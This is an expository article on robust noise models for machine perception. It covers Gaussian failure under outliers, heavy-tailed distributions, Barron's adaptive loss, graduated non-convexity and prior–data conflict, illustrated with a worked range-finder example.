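# Robust likelihoods for corrupted and out-of-distribution inputs in machine perception

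## What a noise model does in machine perception

Machine perception uses sensor data to estimate facts about the physical world, such as the distance to a wall, the letters in a picture, or the path of a road. Sensor data never match those facts exactly, because lenses blur, range finders jitter, and rain scatters light. Every perception program therefore contains a noise model, which is an assumption about how large the errors are and how often they occur. This assumption is often implicit in the choice of loss function. A poor noise model can produce an estimate that is far from the truth but still has high confidence. A robust likelihood is meant to avoid both problems, even when some of the data are bad in ways the designer did not foresee.

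### Perception as inference

The vocabulary comes from Bayesian statistics. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, describe vision as an inverse problem, in which a system has the image and wants the state of the world that produced it. Write $s$ for the scene and $x$ for the data. The prior $p(s)$ gives the plausibility of each scene before any data arrive. The likelihood $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability, or probability density, of the observed data if the scene were $s$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the plausibility of each scene once the data are in:

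$$p(s \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\,p(s)}{p(x)}.$$

The likelihood and the prior both matter. A circular outline in an image fits a sphere and several other objects seen from the right angle. The likelihood doesn't distinguish among them, but the prior favours the sphere. Many systems report only the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the scene with the highest posterior density, and so omit the uncertainty in the full posterior.

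The likelihood has two parts, a forward model and a noise model. The forward model $f(s)$ predicts the data that a scene $s$ would produce; for images, it may be a graphics renderer. The noise model assigns a probability to each possible residual, which is the observed value minus the predicted one.

Mansinghka, Kulkarni and colleagues (2013), in *Approximate Bayesian Image Interpretation using Generative Probabilistic Graphics Programs*, wrote a program to read CAPTCHAs, the distorted strings of characters that websites use to keep out bots. The program represents a scene as a set of letters and digits, each with an identity, position, size and rotation. Graphics code draws the scene, and a Gaussian likelihood compares the drawing with the real image pixel by pixel. On just over 40 images, the program detected 70.6% of the characters, compared with 37.7% for Tesseract, a general text reader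 that the team ran mainly to show how hard the images were. Some websites had broken the strokes or warped the letters in ways the renderer could not reproduce, so even the correct string never matched those images perfectly.

The noise model has to account for that mismatch as well as the sensor's errors. *Learning Inference Models for Computer Vision* (2017) describes the limiting case, in which the designer neglects the imperfections of the graphics system. The likelihood then becomes a delta function, which is zero for every scene whose rendering differs from the image at all. With a real photograph, that would usually rule out every scene, including the true one.

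The usual choice is a Gaussian distribution of some width $\sigma$, the noise scale, with independent errors, so that the likelihoods of the single measurements multiply. (*Stochastic Motion Planning under Partial Observability for Mobile Robots* (2020) treats a laser scan this way, with one factor per beam.) Taking the negative logarithm for $n$ measurements gives

$$-\log p(x \mid s) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(x_i - f_i(s)\bigr)^2 + n\log\sigma + \text{const}.$$

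With $\sigma$ fixed, only the sum of squares depends on the scene, so minimising squared error is the same as maximising a Gaussian likelihood with a fixed noise scale. An engineer who picks squared error for its simplicity is also assuming that noise model. Hamilton, Shelhamer and Freeman (2020), in *It Is Likely That Your Loss Should Be a Likelihood*, recover the ordinary squared error by setting $\sigma = 1$. They also note that changing a single $\sigma$ shared by all the data does not change the best answer, only its probabilistic meaning (how sure one should be of it).

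### Five readings of a wall

Suppose a range finder points at a wall about 2 m away and returns five readings: 2.00, 2.02, 1.98, 2.01 and 5.00 m. The scene is a single number, the distance $d$, and the forward model is trivial, since a wall at distance $d$ should give a reading of $d$. Let the noise scale be 0.05 m and the prior flat, so that it favours no distance over another. The posterior is then a Gaussian centred on the average of the readings:

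$$\hat d = \frac{13.01}{5} = 2.602\ \text{m}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{0.05}{\sqrt 5} = 0.022\ \text{m}.$$

There is no wall at 2.602 m, where the posterior peaks, and no reading lies within half a metre of it. The four good readings average 2.0025 m, which is 27 posterior standard deviations from the peak. The posterior density at 2.0025 m is lower than at the peak by a factor of about $10^{156}$.

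If the wall is at 2.0025 m, the fifth reading is off by about 60 noise scales. Under a Gaussian, it contributes half the square of that error to the negative log-likelihood, about 1,797 units, while the four good readings add almost nothing. Moving the wall to 2.602 m puts each good reading off by about 12 noise scales, which adds some 288 units in all, but it reduces the fifth reading's contribution to 1,150. The total falls to 1,438, so 2.602 m has the higher likelihood, although it fits none of the five readings. A single bad reading can shift the estimate by any amount. If the fifth reading had been 50 m, the estimate would have been 11.6 m.

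The standard deviation of 0.022 m depends only on $\sigma$ and the number of readings. It would be the same if the fifth reading had been 2.00 m, so the stated uncertainty does not reflect the obvious disagreement among the readings.

The obvious repairs do little to correct the estimate. A sensible prior, such as a Gaussian centred on 2 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, moves it only to 2.601 m. Raising $\sigma$ to 1 m instead leaves it at 2.602 m and raises the posterior standard deviation to 0.45 m. This better reflects the uncertainty, but it is very wide for four readings that agree to within 4 cm. More data make matters worse. If one reading in five is still 5.00 m, 500 readings give an estimate of about 2.60 m with a standard deviation of 0.002 m.

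Readings like the fifth happen in practice. *A Rigorously Bayesian Beam Model and an Adaptive Full Scan Model* (2014) lists phantom readings from sonar signals that bounce off walls, cross-talk, errors in the sensor's assumed position or in the map, and failures that return the maximum range. A person stepping in front of the wall would instead have caused a reading that was too short. A Gaussian with a width of 5 cm does not realistically allow for any of these.

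### Corruption of unknown kinds

The classic description of such data comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who in 1964 proposed that the errors follow a mixture,

$$F = (1-\epsilon)\,\Phi + \epsilon H.$$

Most measurements have errors from the normal distribution $\Phi$, and the remaining fraction $\epsilon$ have errors from a distribution $H$, about which the statistician assumes nothing. In the wall data, $\epsilon$ might be around one fifth, and $H$ might be concentrated near an error of 3 m.

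Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, call this the standard way of thinking about contamination, but point out that an estimator's behaviour depends on $\epsilon$ and $H$, which nobody knows in practice, and that the theory often requires $H$ to be symmetric. They show that when the bad readings all fall on one side, as here, even the median does not converge to the true value. The error can still be small. With a wall at 2.00 m and a fifth of the readings far too long, the median settles at about 2.016 m, an error of 1.6 cm, while the average is off by 60 cm.

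Huber's model corrupts measurements at random. *Error bounds of Median-of-means estimators with VC-dimension* (2024) presents both this model and a stricter one, in which an adversary who knows the clean sample and the estimator chooses which measurements to corrupt. Neither model fits fog well, because the chance that fog corrupts a measurement depends on the distance the system is trying to measure, whereas Huber's $\epsilon$ is one number for all the data. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) simulates the loss of returns in LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, by giving a point at distance $d$ a survival probability of $e^{-\alpha d}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 per metre, for example, 82% of the returns from 2 m survive but only 37% of those from 10 m.

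Real corruption also varies in cause, size and spatial pattern. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts camera, LiDAR and radar faults by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults, which combine the others. The 72 perturbations that Lambertenghi and colleagues tested also differ in spatial pattern. Gaussian noise changes every pixel slightly, a cutout removes one region and leaves the rest unchanged, and a rotation of the point cloud preserves every object's shape but misplaces nearly all of the objects.

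Since $H$ is arbitrary, Huber's formula can describe the error of any single measurement in this list. But it assumes that the measurements are independent, so it cannot express how a raindrop on the lens corrupts a whole group of neighbouring pixels at once. The rotation is worse because it corrupts nearly all the data, which violates the assumption of any method that needs a clean majority.

"Unknown" also means that nobody has listed the corruption beforehand. Possenti and colleagues supply 94 routines for simulating faults, which can be combined into 4,371 pairs. They reviewed earlier work and found no systematic catalogue of how concurrent faults interact, so they offer their own taxonomy as a start. A designer who writes a separate noise model for each known fault will still meet out-of-distribution inputs, which are kinds of input that neither the training data nor the stated assumptions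 covered.

### Likelihoods for inputs and likelihoods for outputs

Everything so far has concerned a likelihood for the sensor data, $p(\text{image} \mid \text{scene})$. Models that contain one are generative. Most neural networks for perception are discriminative: they learn $p(\text{label} \mid \text{image})$ directly, without modeling how images arise. Yuille and Kersten note that the best decision depends only on the posterior, so there is arguably no need to learn a likelihood and a prior. But they add that the likelihood and prior may be easier to model when data are limited, and that the Bayesian approach can carry over better to new kinds of image. They cite an edge detector that learned from pictures of house interiors and also performed well on pictures of countryside.

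How a model can handle corrupted data depends on whether its residual is computed on the input or on the label. A generative model can compare an image with its own prediction, find a large residual where there is rain, and give those pixels less weight. In a discriminative network, the residual is the difference between the predicted label and the true one, so it can be computed during training but not in use, when the true label is unavailable.

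This is easy to miss, because a large literature on "robust losses" deals with the training stage only. In the formal set-up of Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, the label $y$ may flip to another of the $K$ classes while the image $x$ stays as it was. One well-studied family consists of symmetric losses, whose values for a prediction $u$, summed over all possible labels, give a constant $C$. If labels flip uniformly at a rate $\eta$, the expected loss is

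$$(1-\eta)\,L(u,y) + \frac{\eta}{K-1}\bigl(C - L(u,y)\bigr) = \Bigl(1 - \frac{\eta K}{K-1}\Bigr)L(u,y) + \text{const}.$$

If the bracket on the right is positive, the same classifier is best for both the noisy and the clean labels. With ten classes, the bracket is positive when fewer than 90% of labels are flipped. The result does not cover cases where $x$ is altered.

Otstot, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied the two problems together in *AugLoss*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with standard cross-entropy or one of three robust losses, then tested them on images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and snow. Some networks were also trained with AugMix, which adds randomly altered copies of each image and rewards consistent predictions across them. The table gives the average error on the corrupted test images, in per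 cent, for cross-entropy and for the α-loss, the robust loss that did best without AugMix.

| Training method | Clean training labels | 40% of training labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.57 | 50.94 |
| α-loss | 28.43 | 35.16 |
| AugMix with cross-entropy | 12.62 | 26.46 |
| AugMix with α-loss | 12.55 | 15.10 |

The α-loss gained almost 16 points when the labels were bad, but nothing when the labels were clean and only the test images were corrupted. In the latter case, the other two robust losses did worse, at 30.02 and 33.81. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger set, one robust loss did beat cross-entropy by about a point with clean labels, but AugMix gained more than nine.

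Modeling the input likelihood does not guarantee robustness either. The wall calculation used a generative model throughout and was still off by 60 cm. The evidence from image classifiers is mixed. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) trained models of $p(\text{input} \mid \text{label})$ and turned them into classifiers with Bayes' rule. These beat four discriminative methods on all five of the paper's tests of distribution shift. On Waterbirds, where the usual link between bird and background is misleading, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 79.4%, against 32.9% for the best discriminative method. But these tests mostly concern misleading correlations, not damaged sensor data. Earlier studies found generative classifiers more resistant to synthetic corruptions, but Li and colleagues caution that the reason may be extra pretraining data or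 something specific to diffusion models. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) reports that its classifier improved on standard ResNets on one of five shifted versions of ImageNet and had no noticeable advantage on the others.

### The order of decisions

A designer first has to identify what may go wrong and when. Bad training labels call for a robust training loss, while inputs corrupted during use call for a likelihood over inputs, or at least training on altered inputs. A designer who chooses an input likelihood then has to choose the forward model and the quantity to compare (pixel colours, depths, learned features), because these determine the residuals.

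The designer can sensibly choose the shape of the noise distribution only after this. For the wall, the designer must decide whether a residual of 3 m should lower the log-likelihood by 1,800 or by something nearer ten, as it would under a heavy-tailed distribution, and whether clutter needs a separate component. The noise scale and the proportion of outliers then need values, which the designer can fix in advance or infer along with the scene. The next decision is whether to treat the measurement errors as independent. Where one cause corrupts many measurements together, the model can allow for correlated errors or treat the cause, such as a shifted camera, as another unknown in the scene. The designer has to make all these choices before choosing an inference algorithm, since a likelihood that tolerates outliers may have several peaks where the Gaussian had one. Testing comes last and should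 include corruptions that played no part in the earlier choices.

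## Choosing the shape of the noise distribution

One bad reading put the Gaussian estimate of the wall's position off by 60 cm, because a Gaussian's density at 60 noise scales is about $10^{782}$ times lower than at its peak. Distributions whose tails fall more slowly penalise such an error less, and the choice among them determines how much a bad reading still affects the estimate.

### Influence and weight

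Let $z = r/\sigma$ be the residual measured in noise scales, and let $\rho(z)$ be the negative log-density, leaving out constants. The influence $\psi(z) = \rho'(z)$ is the strength with which one reading pulls on the estimate. Under a flat prior, the pulls cancel at the MAP estimate. If the weight is $w(z) = \psi(z)/z$, this condition becomes

$$\sum_i w(z_i)\,(x_i - d) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{\sum_i w(z_i)\,x_i}{\sum_i w(z_i)}.$$

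The estimate is therefore a weighted average whose weights depend on the residuals. The table compares five noise models, all with a noise scale of 0.05 m. Huber's distribution is Gaussian up to $k$ noise scales and exponential beyond that, with $k$ set to the usual 1.345.

| Noise model | $\rho(z)$ | Weight | Density at $z=60$, relative to peak | Influence at $z=60$ | Wall estimate (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
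| Gaussian | $z^2/2$ | $1$ | $10^{-782}$ | 60 | 2.602 |
| Laplace | $\lvert z\rvert$ | $1/\lvert z\rvert$ | $10^{-26}$ | 1 | 2.010 |
| Huber | $z^2/2$, then $k\lvert z\rvert - k^2/2$ | $1$, then $k/\lvert z\rvert$ | $10^{-35}$ | 1.345 | 2.019 |
| Student-t, $\nu=4$ | $\frac{\nu+1}{2}\log(1+z^2/\nu)$ | $(\nu+1)/(\nu+z^2)$ | $4\times10^{-8}$ | 0.083 | 2.004 |
| Cauchy | $\log(1+z^2)$ | $2/(1+z^2)$ | $3\times10^{-4}$ | 0.033 | 2.003 |

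The four good readings average 2.0025 m, so any of the last four models removes most of the error. They differ in how hard a reading pulls on the estimate as it gets worse. Under Laplace noise, every reading pulls equally hard at any distance, and the estimate is the median. Under Huber noise, the pull grows up to the threshold and then stays constant, so the bad reading moves the estimate by 17 mm and would move it just as far at 5 m or 50 m. Both densities fall exponentially in the tails, so neither is heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The Student-t and Cauchy densities fall as a power of the residual, and their influence is "redescending", meaning that past a certain point a worse reading pulls less.

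### The Student-t as a Gaussian of uncertain width

The Student-t follows from a simple assumption about sensors. Suppose each error is Gaussian, but the variance differs from measurement to measurement and nobody knows which measurements are the poor ones. Write the variance of measurement $i$ as $\sigma^2/\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is near 1 for an ordinary reading and near 0 for a very bad one. Give $\lambda_i$ a Gamma distribution with shape and rate both equal to $\nu/2$, which has mean 1 and spreads more widely as $\nu$ gets smaller. Averaging over the unknown $\lambda$ gives

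$$p(r) = \int_0^\infty \mathcal N\!\left(r;\,0,\,\sigma^2/\lambda\right)\,\mathrm{Gamma}\!\left(\lambda;\,\tfrac{\nu}{2},\tfrac{\nu}{2}\right)d\lambda \;\propto\; \left(1+\frac{r^2}{\nu\sigma^2}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2},$$

which is the Student-t density with $\nu$ degrees of freedom. It becomes the Cauchy at $\nu = 1$ and approaches the Gaussian as $\nu$ grows. *Bayesian Robustness to Outliers in Linear Regression and Ratio Estimation* (2016) credits the statistician Mike West, writing in 1984, with using such mixtures of Gaussians for errors in regression.

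The same construction supplies the algorithm. Once a residual $r$ is known, Bayes' rule gives a new Gamma distribution for $\lambda$, with shape $(\nu+1)/2$ and rate $(\nu + r^2/\sigma^2)/2$. Its mean is

$$w = \frac{\nu+1}{\nu + r^2/\sigma^2},$$

the weight in the table. It is the expected precision of that measurement, relative to an ordinary one, given how badly the current estimate fits it. Iteratively reweighted least squares alternates between computing these weights and taking the weighted average. On the wall data with $\nu = 4$, starting from 2.602 m, the estimate moves to 2.050, then 2.005, then 2.004 m, where it settles. The good readings end with weights between 1.18 and 1.25, and the 5.00 m reading has

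$$w = \frac{5}{4 + (2.996/0.05)^2} \approx 0.0014.$$

The posterior standard deviation, estimated from the curvature at the peak, is 0.023 m. This is about the same as with the Gaussian, but the average of the good readings now lies well within one standard deviation of the peak.

Moderate errors are harder to deal with than gross ones. The Student-t's influence peaks at $r = \sigma\sqrt{\nu}$, which is 10 cm here. If the fifth reading had been 2.15 m, only three noise scales too long, it would have kept a weight of 0.44 and moved the estimate by 13 mm, whereas the reading that is 3 m too long moves it by 1 mm. A slight miscalibration or a thin mist can do more damage than a total failure because its errors look like good readings with slightly more noise than usual.

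### One formula for many shapes

A designer rarely knows in advance how heavy the tails should be. Barron (2017), in *A General and Adaptive Robust Loss Function*, joined many of the usual choices into one family,

$$\rho(r,\alpha,c) = \frac{b}{\alpha}\left[\left(1+\frac{u^2}{b}\right)^{\alpha/2}-1\right], \qquad u = \frac{r}{c}, \quad b = |\alpha-2|,$$

with limits filling the gaps at $\alpha = 2$ and $\alpha = 0$. The scale $c$ is the width of the region near zero where the loss is roughly quadratic. The shape $\alpha$ sets what happens outside it. At $\alpha = 2$ the loss is half the squared error, and at $\alpha = 1$ a smooth relative of Huber's. The Cauchy loss is at $\alpha = 0$. At $\alpha=-2$ comes the Geman–McClure loss, which levels off at a constant, and in the limit $\alpha \to -\infty$ the Welsch loss, which almost ignores any residual beyond $3c$. The influence redescends whenever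 $\alpha$ is below 1. The family meets the Student-t family only at the Gaussian and the Cauchy.

It would be natural to fit $\alpha$ along with everything else, but minimising $\rho$ over $\alpha$ fails. The loss at any residual gets smaller as $\alpha$ falls, so the best fit always takes the lowest $\alpha$ available and treats all the data as outliers. Barron's remedy was to turn the loss into a probability density and minimise the full negative log-likelihood:

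$$p(r\mid\alpha,c) = \frac{e^{-\rho(r,\alpha,c)}}{c\,Z(\alpha)}, \qquad -\log p = \rho(r,\alpha,c) + \log c + \log Z(\alpha).$$

The partition function $Z(\alpha)$ is the area under $e^{-\rho}$ when $c=1$. A density with more probability in its tails has less near the centre, and the $\log Z$ term in the negative log-likelihood accounts for this. Since $Z(2) = \sqrt{2\pi}$ and $Z(0) = \pi\sqrt2$, the negative log-likelihood of a reading with no error is 0.57 higher under the Cauchy than under the Gaussian. For five clean readings, the Gaussian's total is lower by nearly 3. With the wall at 2.0025 m and the fifth reading at 5.00 m, the Cauchy's larger $\log Z$ still adds nearly 3, but its loss on the bad reading is about 1,790 lower, so the fit selects heavy tails for these data.

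The remedy stops working below $\alpha = 0$, because the loss then never exceeds $(\alpha-2)/\alpha$. For Geman–McClure this bound is 2, so $e^{-\rho}$ never falls below $e^{-2}$, about 13.5% of its peak. Any curve that stays above a positive floor has infinite area under it, so no constant can make it a density. Barron's automatic fit therefore covers only $\alpha \ge 0$, which excludes the shapes that suppress outliers most strongly.

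Chebrolu, Läbe and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Robust Kernels for Non-Linear Least Squares Problems*, recovered them by measuring the area only between $-\tau$ and $\tau$:

$$\tilde Z(\alpha) = \int_{-\tau}^{\tau} e^{-\rho(r,\alpha,1)}\,dr .$$

This is finite for every $\alpha$. Their algorithm starts at $\alpha = 2$ and searches a grid from $-10$ to $2$ for the value that makes the current residuals most probable. It then re-estimates the scene by reweighted least squares with that $\alpha$, and repeats. The scale $c$ stays fixed. Truncation amounts to assuming that no residual exceeds $\tau$, which they set to $10c$. In the wall example that would be 0.5 m, and the bad reading's residual is six times as large. Chebrolu and colleagues argue that breaking the assumption does little harm, because very large residuals only drive $\alpha$ towards its lower end, where their weights are practically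 zero.

The partition function is easy to leave out. Kundu, Kanjilal and Uysal (2026), in *Robust Learning under Non-Gaussian Noise with Adaptive Log-Correntropy Loss*, train autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, with the loss

$$\log\left(1 + (|r|/\sigma)^{\alpha}\right), \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

Its influence is bounded and fades as $\alpha/|r|$ for large residuals. They learn $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ together with the network by minimising the loss without a normalising term. Raising $\sigma$ always lowers this loss, so only their upper limit on $\sigma$ stops it from growing indefinitely. Adding the logarithm of the normaliser, $2\pi\sigma/(\alpha\sin(\pi/\alpha))$, would let the residuals determine both parameters.

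The loss still did well in the paper's tests, which added Cauchy noise and random spikes to images and then classified them from their compressed features. On heavily corrupted MNIST digits, it reached 88.2% accuracy, compared with 83.5% for squared error and 85.8% for a tuned robust loss of fixed shape. On CIFAR-10, it beat the fixed-shape robust loss by 0.7 points. These results support using a robust loss more clearly than they support learning its shape this way.

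### What learning the shape gained

Barron tested the full likelihood on a variational autoencoder, a generative model of images, trained on photographs of faces. The score was a lower bound on the log-likelihood of unseen images, so higher is better. On pixels, the model scored 8,662 with Gaussian noise, 9,602 with Cauchy noise, and 10,240 with a separately learned shape for each pixel. On wavelet coefficients, which describe an image by its detail at several scales, the scores were 31,505, 35,779 and 36,316, in the same order. A Student-t with learned degrees of freedom scored 10,177 on pixels and 36,373 on wavelets, so the gain came from adjustable tails, and Barron's particular formula added little. No single shape shared by all the coefficients scored as well as separately learned shapes. The learned noise was nearly Gaussian around the eyes and mouth and nearly Cauchy in the background.

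In a second experiment, a network learned to estimate depth from single images by predicting how one view of a street should look from another position. Barron's summary error fell from 0.398 to 0.332 when his adaptive loss replaced the original absolute-error loss. Much of this improvement came from comparing wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. With that change and $\alpha$ fixed at 1, which is close to the original loss, the error was already 0.356. The best fixed shape gave 0.349, so learning the shape reduced the error by about another 5%.

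Hamilton and colleagues repeated the face experiment with different ways of setting the shape and scale. Using one pair of parameters for the whole dataset gave a squared reconstruction error of 225.8, and letting a network predict a pair for every pixel of every image lowered it to 222.3. Fitting a separate pair for each training image raised it to 244.2 and took 2.7 times as long as standard Gaussian training, so extra freedom in the noise model can make the reconstruction worse.

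Chebrolu and colleagues estimated a vehicle's motion on 11 sequences from KITTI, a collection of driving recordings. Their adaptive loss had an average position error of 2.03% of the distance travelled, compared with 2.35% for Barron's version, 2.27% for a fixed Geman–McClure loss and 6.34% for Huber. Most of Huber's average comes from a single sequence with an error of 49%. On the other ten sequences Huber averages about 2.1%, slightly better than the adaptive loss, and its rotation error was lower overall. The adaptive loss prevented one very large error but was slightly less accurate elsewhere, which seems a good trade for a vehicle.

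### Residuals with several components

The losses above take a single number, but many residuals are vectors. The mismatch between two 3D points has three components, and that between two poses (position plus orientation) has six. Programs usually apply a one-dimensional loss to the vector's length, scaled by its covariance. Hitchcox and Forbes (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that this gives good measurements too little weight. If all $n$ components are Gaussian, the scaled length follows a chi distribution, whose most common value is $\sqrt{n-1}$, not zero. For a pose that is $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$. At that length the Welsch loss gives an ordinary measurement a weight of $e^{-2.5} \approx 0.08$, compared with a full weight of 1.

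Their correction fits a chi-like distribution to the histogram of residual lengths to estimate the most common length. Measurements with shorter residuals get a weight of 1, and the adaptive loss applies only to the excess above that length. They tested it by aligning pairs of laser scans from a stairwell, a mountain plain and a wood, with 180 trials at each. The corrected loss improved on the starting position in 95.6% of trials, compared with 90.0% for both Barron's version and Chebrolu and colleagues'. In the wood, 90% of its position errors were below 5.2 cm, compared with 7.2 cm for Barron's and 22.8 cm for Chebrolu and colleagues', which had extended the range of $\alpha$. But a simple rule that discards the worst-fitting points succeeded in 91.5% of trials, also more than either older adaptive loss.

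A multivariate Student-t avoids most of the problem. If one $\lambda$ governs all $n$ components of a measurement, the derivation above gives a weight of $(\nu+n)/(\nu+\|z\|^2)$. For a pose with $n = 6$, $\nu = 4$ and a typical length $\|z\| = \sqrt5$, the weight is 1.11, compared with 0.56 from the one-dimensional formula.

### Several peaks, and graduated non-convexity

Redescending influence can give the likelihood more than one peak. With $\nu = 4$, the likelihood of the wall data has a second peak at 4.986 m, which corresponds to treating the single long reading as correct and the other four as outliers. The density there is lower than at the main peak by a factor of about $10^{22}$, but a reweighting algorithm that starts beyond about 4.4 m still converges to the second peak, because the good readings are far from its estimate and get weights near 0.001. This could easily happen in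 a program that starts from its latest reading.

In Barron's family, the loss is convex only for $\alpha \ge 1$. A convex loss with a linear forward model has no false peaks, but Yang, Antonante and colleagues (2019), in *Graduated Non-Convexity for Robust Spatial Perception*, note that convex losses remain sensitive to gross outliers and tolerate only a small share of them. Their way out is graduated non-convexity, an older idea from computer vision: solve an easy convex version of the problem and deform it gradually into the hard one. For the Geman–McClure loss with threshold $\bar c$, the adjustable version is

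$$\rho_\mu(r) = \frac{r^2}{1 + r^2/(\mu\bar c^2)}.$$

When $\mu$ is very large this is the squared error, and at $\mu = 1$ it is the Geman–McClure loss. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start with a very large $\mu$ and solve the ordinary least-squares problem, with all weights equal to 1.
2. Compute each residual $r_i$ and set its weight to $w_i = \left(\mu\bar c^2/(r_i^2+\mu\bar c^2)\right)^2$.
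3. Solve the weighted least-squares problem with these weights.
4. Reduce $\mu$ and return to step 2, stopping once $\mu$ has reached 1 and the estimate has settled.

The weight formula comes from a result by Michael Black and Anand Rangarajan, who showed that minimising a robust loss is equivalent to minimising $w r^2 + \Phi(w)$ over both the scene and a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, where $\Phi$ is a penalty for ignoring data. For the loss above, $\Phi(w) = \mu\bar c^2(\sqrt w - 1)^2$, and setting the derivative of the sum with respect to $w$ to zero gives step 2.

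On the wall data with $\bar c = 0.15$ m, step 1 gives the average, 2.602 m. One update at each of $\mu = 400$, 40, 4 and 1 then gives 2.277, 2.013, 2.003 and 2.003 m. The bad reading starts with a weight of 0.37 and loses that weight while the estimate is still moving towards the majority. The method uses no initial guess, so it cannot start at 5.00 m.

Yang and colleagues report that their solvers withstood 70–80% outliers in tasks such as aligning point clouds, but they do not claim that the method always finds the global optimum. The method also needs a solver that finds the best answer to each weighted problem in step 3. Such solvers exist for several geometric tasks, but generally not when the forward model is a graphics renderer, where even the squared-error problem may have several optima.

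In Barron's formula, $\alpha$ itself can be lowered gradually from 2 in the same way. Jung, Hitchcox and Forbes (2023) did this in *An Adaptive Graduated Nonconvexity Loss Function for Robust Nonlinear Least-Squares Solutions*, learning the final value $\alpha^*$ from the residuals and setting the shape to $(\alpha^*\mu+2)/(\mu+1)$ as $\mu$ grows from zero. In 540 scan alignments per method, the graduated versions converged more often than the plain ones at every level of starting error, and the gap widened as the starting error grew. Also learning the shape gave no clear benefit. In the hardest trials on the mountain plain, with starting errors of up to 45° and 1 m, the 90th percentile of the rotation error was 8.6° for the learned shape, against 0.74° for Yang and colleagues' fixed Geman–McClure version.

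All of this concerns finding one best estimate. If two readings were 2 m and two were 5 m, the data would support both peaks, and a program that reported only one would hide an ambiguity that the full posterior preserves.

### When the prior and the data disagree

So far the prior has been flat, and there have been enough good readings to outweigh the bad one. With a single reading, only the prior can provide evidence against it. Suppose a map puts the wall at 2.00 m, the sensor returns 5.00 m, and the prior and noise distributions both have a scale of 0.05 m. The estimate then depends on the shapes of the two distributions.

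| Prior from the map | Sensor noise | Posterior peak |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gaussian | 3.500 m |
| Gaussian | Student-t, $\nu=4$ | 2.004 m |
| Student-t, $\nu=4$ | Gaussian | 4.996 m |
| Student-t, $\nu=4$ | Student-t, $\nu=4$ | 2.003 m and 4.997 m, equally high |

Two Gaussians compromise on a distance that neither source supports, with a standard deviation of only 3.5 cm. In the mixed cases, the posterior discards the source with the heavier tail. To see why, write $\pi(d)$ for the prior and $f$ for the noise density. The posterior for a reading $x$ is proportional to

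$$\pi(d)\,\frac{f(x-d)}{f(x)},$$

since dividing by $f(x)$ changes nothing that depends on $d$. For Student-t noise, the fraction tends to 1 for every fixed $d$ as $x$ moves away, so with a Gaussian prior the posterior returns to the prior as though the reading had never arrived. For Gaussian noise the fraction is $e^{(2xd-d^2)/2\sigma^2}$, which favours larger $d$ ever more strongly. Laplace noise of width $b$ lies in between. Its fraction tends to $e^{d/b}$, a constant tilt, so the reading keeps a limited pull forever. Exchanging the roles of $\pi$ and $f$ gives the reverse case, in which a heavy-tailed prior yields to the data.

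Statisticians call this the theory of conflict resolution. According to *Hellinger Distance and Bayesian Non-Parametrics* (2013), Bruno de Finetti described in 1961 how a Bayesian analysis could reject outliers automatically. Philip Dawid gave conditions in 1973 under which posterior expectations return to their prior values, and Anthony O'Hagan generalised them in 1979. For larger samples, *Bayesian Model Robustness via Disparities* (2011) defines a group of observations as rejected if, as the group moves off to infinity, the posterior reverts to what it would be without that group.

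When both distributions are Student-t, their degrees of freedom determine whether the posterior favors the map or the sensor when the two disagree. The ratio of posterior mass near the map's value to mass near the reading scales roughly as the separation between them raised to the power $\nu_{\text{prior}} - \nu_{\text{noise}}$. A designer who trusts the map more than the sensor should therefore give the sensor the heavier tail. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) treats the opposite case, where the data are trustworthy and the prior comes from an older or different source. It puts the heavy tails on the prior, with the aim of getting much the same answer as a light-tailed prior when there is no conflict.

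The theory has gaps that matter for perception. It concerns outliers infinitely far away, but near ones do the most harm, as the 2.15 m reading showed. Most of its results cover simple location and regression models, and O'Hagan and Luis Pericchi noted in a 2012 review that models in common use often fall outside it. A rejected outlier can also still affect the inferred noise scale $\sigma$. At large residuals, the Student-t density is proportional to $\sigma^\nu r^{-(\nu+1)}$, and *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* (2024) shows that the factor $\sigma^\nu$ remains in the posterior after the outlier's position no longer matters. This factor has no effect when $\sigma$ is fixed, but if the program infers $\sigma$ from the same data, each outlier pushes it upwards. *Bayesian Robustness to Outliers in Linear Regression and Ratio Estimation* proposes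 even heavier tails, which fall roughly as $1/r$ with a logarithmic correction, to remove this effect.

### Which shape to use

A Gaussian is appropriate when something else, such as an explicit clutter component, already handles the bad measurements and the remaining errors are sums of many small effects. It is also appropriate when even a very surprising reading should override the prior. Using a Gaussian only because squared error is convenient is hard to defend for an outdoor camera or LiDAR.

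Huber's distribution suits problems with few outliers and no reliable starting point. With a linear forward model, its likelihood has no false peaks, and with $k = 1.345$ it keeps about 95% of the Gaussian's efficiency on clean data. The Laplace also avoids false peaks and has no threshold to set, but when the noise is Gaussian, its location estimate, the median, needs about 57% more readings than the average for the same precision. Both distributions give permanently biased estimates when the bad readings all fall on one side.

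The Student-t with a small $\nu$ is the best default for unanticipated corruption. It is a proper density with a simple reweighting rule that gradually reduces the weight of outlying measurements, without a hard cut-off. The Cauchy fits data in which gross errors are common. Separate shapes for different pixels or wavelet coefficients are worth learning when there is plenty of training data, provided the partition function stays in the objective. The bounded losses below $\alpha = 0$ suit geometric problems with very many false matches, where graduated non-convexity can handle initialization and a single estimate is enough.

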